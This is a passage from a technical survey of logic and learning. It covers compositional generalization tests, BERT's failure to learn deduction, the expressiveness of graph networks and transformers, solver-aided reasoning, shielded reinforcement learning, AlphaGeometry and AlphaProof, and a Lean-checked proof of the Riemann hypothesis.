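| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data contained every combination of "walk", "run" and "look", so the networks had thousands of examples of what "twice" and "and" do. Someone who knows the rule "to do X twice, do X and then do X again" can apply it to "jump" immediately, because X is a variable. The networks did well on "turn left" only because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%, so the networks were learning to use "jump" gradually, from examples.

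Even the successes were odd. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the data shows that "jump" belongs with "walk" except that both can be a complete command. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. Other designs did better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports large improvements from this separation, which people built into the model. Convolutional networks also improved, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors weren't systematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

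### Practice at combining words

Six years after the first SCAN tests, Lake and Baroni got very different results by changing how they trained the network (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts.

In their method, each training episode has its own small language. If the examples show that "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED, the network has to work out that "wif fep" means GREEN GREEN GREEN. In the next episode "fep" may mean something else, so memorizing its meaning doesn't help. Being able to infer meanings from a few examples and combine them helps in all 100,000 episodes. Training a network to acquire this skill is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

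Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a test of this kind, and the participants gave the answer that the rules require 80.7% of the time. In its most systematic training run, the transformer did so 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled at random according to its probabilities, and 100% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. It matched people closely partly because its training data included typical human mistakes in roughly the proportions that people make them. The perfect score is better evidence than the close match that a standard network can be systematic.

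The method also solved the "jump" test. With meta-learning, the network got 0.22% of the commands wrong, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Lake and Baroni had repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during training, which takes some knowledge of which words are interchangeable. On SCAN's longer action sequences, however, the network still got everything wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the network has practised similar tasks, but doesn't automatically extend to forms of generalization it hasn't practised.

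This refutes the view that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. But it doesn't quite show that networks learn rules from data alone, because people designed the episodes so that only systematic behaviour would succeed.

### Suitable weights that training misses

Deduction allows a stricter test because a program can compute the right answer to every problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used problems such as "Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If smart and cautious, sad. Is Alice sad?" The rules are Horn clauses without variables, and a proof takes at most six steps. They tested BERT, a transformer from 2018, which had to answer yes or no without writing out its working or using a solver.

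Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT can represent the correct procedure. They set the weights by hand so that the first layer organizes the input and each later layer applies all the rules once. With twelve layers, this version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT on examples, which they generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "answers first" method decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set, only with different probabilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by length of proof:

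| Training | Test | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

A network that had learned to deduce would do equally well on both kinds of problem. Training on a mixture of the two didn't produce such a network. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the "answers first" method, accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

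BERT had learned to use statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule never removes a conclusion, so a problem with more rules is more likely to have the answer yes. The answer was yes for 92.7% of the "rules first" problems with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from most of the training data, accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But many other clues, such as the number of facts or the average length of a rule, are hard to remove together. Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 55 times as many problems to balance the answers for just one combination of three clues.

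These results show the difference between expressiveness (whether any weights compute the right function) and learnability (whether training finds them with a realistic amount of data and computation). Unlike the perceptron rule, gradient descent doesn't always find suitable weights when they exist. With BERT, it found other weights that were almost as accurate on the training problems.

This outcome is consistent with PAC theory, whose guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. The errors also differ from the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues studied, because a shortcut can fit all possible data perfectly, whereas counting the rules sometimes gives the wrong answer. With unlimited data and perfect training, only correct deduction would have made no errors.

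Zhang and colleagues tested one fairly small network, and it had to answer without writing any intermediate steps. Their claim that the result extends naturally to other neural models is therefore too broad.

### Which logics match which networks

Mathematicians have worked out what the weights can express in some kinds of network. The most exact results concern graph neural networks, which process objects connected by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. Each object starts with a list of numbers that encodes properties such as its colour. In every layer, the network adds up the lists of an object's neighbours and combines the total with the object's own list.

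*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) proves that the first-order properties these networks can recognize are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic. Formulas in this logic can count, but only among neighbours. They can express "this object is red and has at least two blue neighbours" but not "this object is red and there is a blue object somewhere".

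A network with L layers can't recognize the second property because information moves only one link per layer. In a chain of L + 2 red objects, nothing about the last object has reached the first after L layers. If the last object turns blue, the property becomes true of the first object, but the network's answer for it stays the same. Minsky and Papert's proof about connectedness relied on a similar limit, since no test covered both ends of the figure.

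The remedy is a readout, which adds up the lists of all the objects in the graph and gives every object the total. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with readouts can express every property definable in FOC2, which is first-order logic with counting and only two variables. They left open whether such networks can express any other first-order properties. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) proved that they can. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, still describe finding a logic that exactly matches these networks as a difficult open question, though they found one for graphs in which each object has at most a fixed number of neighbours.

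The experiments by Barceló and colleagues also show that a network can fail to learn a rule it is able to express. A single layer with a readout learned "red, with a blue object somewhere" perfectly, while seven layers without readouts reached only 89% on chains. But on a property with three nested conditions, which is also in FOC2, the best network with readouts reached 81.7% on its own training data, and adding layers did not significantly improve the result.

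Transformers can relate words however far apart they are. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every word a weighted average of information from other words, with weights that depend on the content. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits a transformer when a problem needs a longer chain of reasoning.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, translated this limit into logic. They assumed that the number of digits in the network's calculations grows only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Any such transformer that answers yes or no is then equivalent to a sentence of first-order logic with one additional quantifier, M, which means "for at least half of all positions". For example,

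M i a(i) ∧ M j b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

is true of a string such as "aaabbb". At least half of the letters are a and at least half are b, so there are equally many of each, and no b comes before an a.

The translation works only from transformers to logic, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic have no equivalent transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses a closely related logic to describe transformers that receive extra blank symbols with their input.

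*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of circuits. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A majority gate is a McCulloch–Pitts neuron that fires when more than half of its inputs are active.

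Deduction with Horn clauses, for proofs of any length, is probably outside TC⁰. It is one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so if TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. Few researchers expect this, but nobody has ruled it out. The hand-built BERT is consistent with this limit, since its twelve layers handle ten steps and an eleventh step would need another layer.

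### What written steps add

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can run through its layers as many times as it needs. The number of steps makes a large difference, as results from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta show:

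| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages, and probably problems outside TC⁰ |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone lists a long series of swaps. Tracking the ball is a regular-language problem, and a transformer of fixed depth probably can't solve it for lists of every length. The task becomes easy if the model can write out intermediate steps, because it can record the ball's position after each swap and use only that position and the next swap to work out the new one.

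The proof for polynomial time extends this idea. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer outputs the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer looks up what the machine wrote when it was last there.

These theorems weaken one argument for adding a symbolic component. Belle and Marcus argue that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable because substituting one symbol for another and using properties such as transitivity are hallmarks of logical reasoning. But a transformer that writes out enough steps can express any reasoning that a solver completes in polynomial time. The theorems don't show that training produces such a transformer, or that it would carry out thousands of steps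 without a mistake, so there may still be good practical reasons for using a solver.

### Handing the problem to a solver

In 2023, Liangming Pan and colleagues used a system called Logic-LM to compare the two options. A language model translates the question into formulas, and a solver or theorem prover works out the answer. If the solver reports an error in the formulas, the model can revise them. In the example of Alice's family, the model would write the parent facts, the grandparent rule and a query, and a program like Prolog would answer the query.

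With GPT-4 as the language model, Pan and colleagues reported these percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Answer only | Reasoning in text | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: chains of simple rules | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter: facts and rules in plain English | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| FOLIO: problems in first-order logic | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction: putting objects in order | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
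| AR-LSAT: puzzles from law school admission tests | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

The solver helped on four of the five tests, and on average Logic-LM beat reasoning in text by about five percentage points. Pan and colleagues reported an average relative gain, across all the language models they tried, of 18.4% over reasoning in text and 39.2% over answering directly.

On PrOntoQA, the exception, GPT-4 was already almost perfect when it reasoned in text, so translating problems for a solver mostly introduced errors. A solver doesn't make mistakes in deduction, but it can't correct a formula that misstates the question. The low score on the law school puzzles also suggests that translation was the harder part, since a solver can quickly finish puzzles that small once they are stated correctly.

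GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures describe the models of 2023. But even the best model that Bortolotti and colleagues tested in 2026 made mistakes in translation.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025, companies were training models to write long chains of thought. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in "The Illusion of Thinking". The models had to solve puzzles in text, without running code. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so researchers can easily control the difficulty by changing the number of disks.

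On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but all the models failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Belle and Marcus cite the study as evidence that language models are unreliable at complex reasoning.

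Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper that named the AI model Claude Opus as co-author and that he later described as partly a joke. Two of its objections were sound. The 15-disk test requires 32,767 moves, but Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than two per move. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet models were marked as failing when they didn't solve it. Lawsen also found that several models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The program needs only one recursive rule: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top.

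Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles with a better design. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even though the 255-move solution fits easily within the limit on output length.

Small error rates add up over many moves, so scores can drop sharply without a sudden loss of ability. With 99.9% accuracy per move and independent errors, a model would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time but with twelve disks less than 2% of the time. This could explain much of the collapse, but not why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

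The original study therefore shows that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by writing out each step. It doesn't show that they had learned nothing about the procedure, since they could write a program for it. Few people could write out a thousand moves without a mistake either, but a conventional program can do so every time, which is a good reason to let a model run code.

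### Late 2026

Current models can carry out much longer arguments. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues published TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Each is well defined, has an unpublished solution and would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

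This is strong evidence that language models can solve problems that weren't in their training data. A calculation of this length has many steps that depend on each other, and the model couldn't have copied the answers from published solutions. But physics calculations don't test deduction in isolation, as the work of Zhang and colleagues did, and nobody changed the problems systematically to see whether accuracy would fall.

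A final score also doesn't separate what a model works out in text from what it computes with software. Marra and colleagues describe symbolic methods as already central to the development of frontier models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers both to answer questions and to get feedback in training. Even a model tested without these tools may therefore have gained some of its ability from them. The studies of SCAN and BERT were much cleaner tests of learning from data alone, because their networks had no such help at any stage.

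If the 50 calculations are a fair sample of their kind, a score of 49 means the model's true success rate is probably at least 89%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Any particular answer could still be wrong, and the success rate may not hold for problems from another source, just as BERT's high scores did not.

A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was correct, since two mistakes can cancel out. Checking a proof with a program removes this doubt, at least for the formal version of the question, and one valid proof is enough regardless of how reliable its author has been.

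## 2001 to 2026: Reinforcement learning with logical tasks and proof checkers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns through trial and reward. A second program can supply the reward by checking whether the learner's answers are right. The best-known results come from using proof checkers this way, but researchers first used logic to describe the learner's situation, its task and the limits on its actions.

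All of these designs build on methods such as Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The value is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, such as 0.9, for every step of delay. After each step, the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

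Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

### Situations described by relations

The simplest Q-learner keeps its estimates in a table with an entry for every pair of situation and action. Such a table is useless when the number of objects changes. Five blocks can form 501 arrangements of stacks, and ten can form 58,941,091, none of which appears in the table for five blocks.

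In 2001 Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens combined Q-learning with inductive logic programming. Their method, relational reinforcement learning, describes a situation by facts such as `on(a, b)` and `clear(a)`, and replaces Q-learning's table of values with a decision tree whose tests can contain variables. The learner doesn't know in advance what its actions do. If the goal is to get every block onto the floor, it can learn a policy such as "move X to the floor if X is on another block and nothing is on X", which works for any number of blocks.

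The same policy works with more blocks, but the values change. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for the last move and γ is 0.9. The first correct move from a tower of three blocks has a value of 0.9, because one more move has to follow. From a tower of ten, the value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Džeroski and his co-authors therefore trained a second tree that records only whether an action is the best one, and this tree worked better when the number of blocks changed.

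### Tasks written as machines

A reward often depends on what happened earlier. A robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office should earn nothing for entering the office without coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, express such a task as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of stages and rules for moving between them. In their version, the robot also fails if it steps on a decoration and breaks it:

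| Stage | Condition | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs coffee | coffee ∧ ¬broken | Has coffee | 0 |
| Needs coffee | broken | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | office ∧ ¬broken | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | broken | End | 0 |

The conditions are formulas of propositional logic, and the stage stays the same if none of them holds. The robot learns a separate value for each combination of position, stage and action.

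Most learners receive only the reward, but this one can also use the table. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that this step earned nothing. Under the table's rules, the same step would have earned 1 in the "has coffee" stage, so the robot can also update the step's value for that stage. If its estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, that value rises to 0.5 before the robot has ever held a coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. It works because a step moves the robot to the same place in either stage.

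Counterfactual experience sped up learning by very different amounts on different tasks. In an office grid with four tasks, robots that used it soon found the best policy, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning. Their lead was smaller with only one task to learn. In a larger grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, ordinary Q-learning did very badly. The gap was widest for a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points. With counterfactual experience it learned to complete nine laps in the time allowed, while an ordinary learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

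With counterfactual experience, the robot has to take fewer steps, but each step requires more computation because the robot updates a value for every stage. It also helped little when the running robot had to pass a series of checkpoints and earned a reward only at the last, because until the robot got there, no step would have earned the reward, whichever stage it was in. A different method, which learns a separate skill for each change of stage, did best on this task. But it finishes each stage as fast as possible, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on the way to the office.

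A reward machine has finitely many stages, so it can't express a task that requires counting without limit. The robot also needs a detector for events such as "coffee". If that detector is a neural network, its symbols may have the wrong meanings, as in any neurosymbolic system.

### Actions that a shield blocks

A penalty can discourage a dangerous action, but an ordinary learner may have to try the action to discover the penalty. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, avoid this by adding a shield. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Another lets the learner choose any action and replaces unsafe choices. The second version also works with a learner that has finished training, but the shield has to stay on permanently because the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions.

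Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Temporal logic can express these rules with operators such as G, for "always", and X, for "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100).

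Opening the valve may add 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Within such limits, the learner is free to discover which water levels save the most energy.

An algorithm builds the shield by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. It first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The shield allows every action that is certain to avoid the marked states and blocks the rest. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

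The guarantee holds however badly the learner performs, but it assumes that the model of the environment includes everything that can happen. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, a tank that starts at 93 litres can reach 102. The proof doesn't cover this case, because any departure from the model counts as a win for the controller in the game. The guarantee also assumes that the water gauge is accurate.

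In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that people seldom know how the environment behaves as precisely as most shields require. Their shield needs only a set of possible values for each probability, and it protects against the worst of them. The learner can estimate these sets from samples with a PAC guarantee. When it does, the method combines a rule in temporal logic with a statistical bound, and the shield keeps the risk below the chosen limit with high probability rather than with certainty.

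### AlphaGeometry

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because a formal problem has no sensors or faulty valves. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for plane geometry. The program learns by imitation instead of reward, but it shows clearly how a network and a logical program can divide the work of finding a proof.

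The logical part is a deduction engine. It applies Horn clauses about points, such as "if M is the midpoint of AB, then AM = MB", and uses algebra to combine angles, ratios and distances. It derives new statements from the premises until it reaches the conclusion or can derive no more.

The engine can't introduce new points, and many proofs need them. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A simple proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C are equal. There are infinitely many points one could add, and the engine has no way to choose among them. AlphaGeometry therefore uses a language model to propose a construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC", after which the engine tries again. This repeats until the engine finds a proof or the search reaches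 a limit.

Very few olympiad geometry proofs exist in a formal language, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, derived the consequences, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs depended on a point that was not needed to state the conclusion or to construct the objects in it. They moved each such point from the problem into the proof, which gave them an example of a useful construction. The final collection had over 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9% of the proofs contained such constructions.

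The test consisted of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students:

| Method | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from handwritten rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

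This was close to an average gold medallist's level in geometry. The language model made a large difference, but only after training on the engine's proofs, since GPT-4's constructions helped the engine solve just one more problem. People had translated the problems into the engine's language, which could express only 75% of the geometry problems they considered.

### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

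AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry, while Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, can express nearly every kind of mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean appeals to mathematicians because they often find a small error in a finished proof, and Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand.

A Lean user builds a proof from commands called tactics. Each tactic changes a list of known facts and remaining goals. For example, two tactics prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" for any statements P and Q:

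```
intro P Q h
simp [h]
```

The first assumes "P and Q", names this fact `h`, and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The second uses `h` to simplify the goal, which completes the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole proof, so an error in a tactic can't make an invalid proof pass.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) turns this process into a game. Each position is Lean's list of facts and goals, and each move is a tactic. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or time runs out. The system, AlphaProof, receives −1 for every tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the value of the resulting position is −5, counting only the longer part, instead of −8, counting both. This encourages AlphaProof to divide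 problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof uses a transformer with 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and estimate how much work remains. A search program, modelled on the one in DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, then tries sequences of tactics, concentrating on the most promising ones. AlphaProof learns from experience the kind of rules of thumb that Newell, Shaw and Simon had to write by hand for the Logic Theorist.

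The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, often with many versions of one problem.

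AlphaProof can learn even from mistranslated problems, because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, if the original problem is to show that 2n is greater than n for every positive whole number n, the translation might leave out "positive". The new statement is false, because it fails for 0, but AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. It improves its choice of tactics only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, so it isn't trained on arguments that are persuasive but invalid. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

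For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the question. It generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, and practises on them by the same method. The table shows how computation affected its success on past IMO problems (without geometry) and on problems from the Putnam competition for university students:

| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
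|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computation rises 360,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the Putnam score doubles and the IMO score rises by about three-quarters. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

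### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry program, had reached silver-medal level on that year's IMO problems. Experts had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

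AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for the whole paper. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

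A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither used a proof checker during the test. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

A proof checker is therefore not essential for solving olympiad problems, though these models may have learned from one in training. Formal systems had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems too, and Lean's official timeline dates Aristotle's public release to October 2025. The main practical difference is that Lean checks Aristotle's proofs, while experts check those of the other models. Experts can grade six short proofs by hand, but not every long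 proof that a model might produce.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

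Alpöge posted a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and also established the generalized hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take about 197 days.

People had supplied the question in a form Lean could use. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. That statement was essential because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Since it was public before the proof existed, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

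Alpöge's contribution is harder to separate from Claude's. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Given the length of the code, Claude must have written most of it, but Alpöge's account suggests that both contributed to the decisive ideas.

Lean's part was to check the proof, and people then checked that they had used Lean correctly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies the proof on four grounds:

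- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

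The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo with the help of an AI coding tool. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The second finding rules out a hidden assumption in the proof. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, also checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the results depend. A shortened version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

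These checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on the Lean code to prove the thirteen statements from which it derived the hypothesis.

### Integration or tool use?

Belle and Marcus count AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, and Trinh and colleagues use the same word for AlphaGeometry. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof as a prominent example of neural and symbolic parts that complement each other. The geometry results support this view, because AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 problems without a language model and 25 with one. In AlphaProof, Lean checks the final proofs and also determines which proofs the network learns from, so the symbolic part affects the network's weights.

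The opposing view is that these systems are neural networks with a useful tool. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof as a reinforcement learning agent and Lean as its environment, which gives Lean the same role as the program that applies the rules of chess while AlphaZero plays. Those rules are also symbolic, but the term "union of logic and learning" would be very broad if it included AlphaZero for that reason. Belle and Marcus acknowledge a similar difficulty in a footnote and leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver.

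Where a system keeps what it learns seems to matter more than whether it has a symbolic part. AlphaProof learned in training which tactics suit which goals, and all of that knowledge is in its network's weights. The training did not change Lean. Metagol, by contrast, can add a learned rule to its background knowledge and use it in the next task. AlphaProof also works with a fixed library of concepts, and Hubert and colleagues regard inventing new ones as a major step still to come.

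The Riemann proof goes further in this respect, because its files contain definitions and theorems that other people and programs can reuse. The result is therefore logical knowledge, and it includes what Bringsjord and Govindarajulu demanded of a learner, a justification that others can inspect. But the skill that produced it is still in a network, where nobody can read it as a set of rules.

The two parts also have separate standards of success. Lean guarantees that any proof it accepts is valid, but the network may not find one. This is a good division of labour, though it doesn't require a theory that covers both parts.
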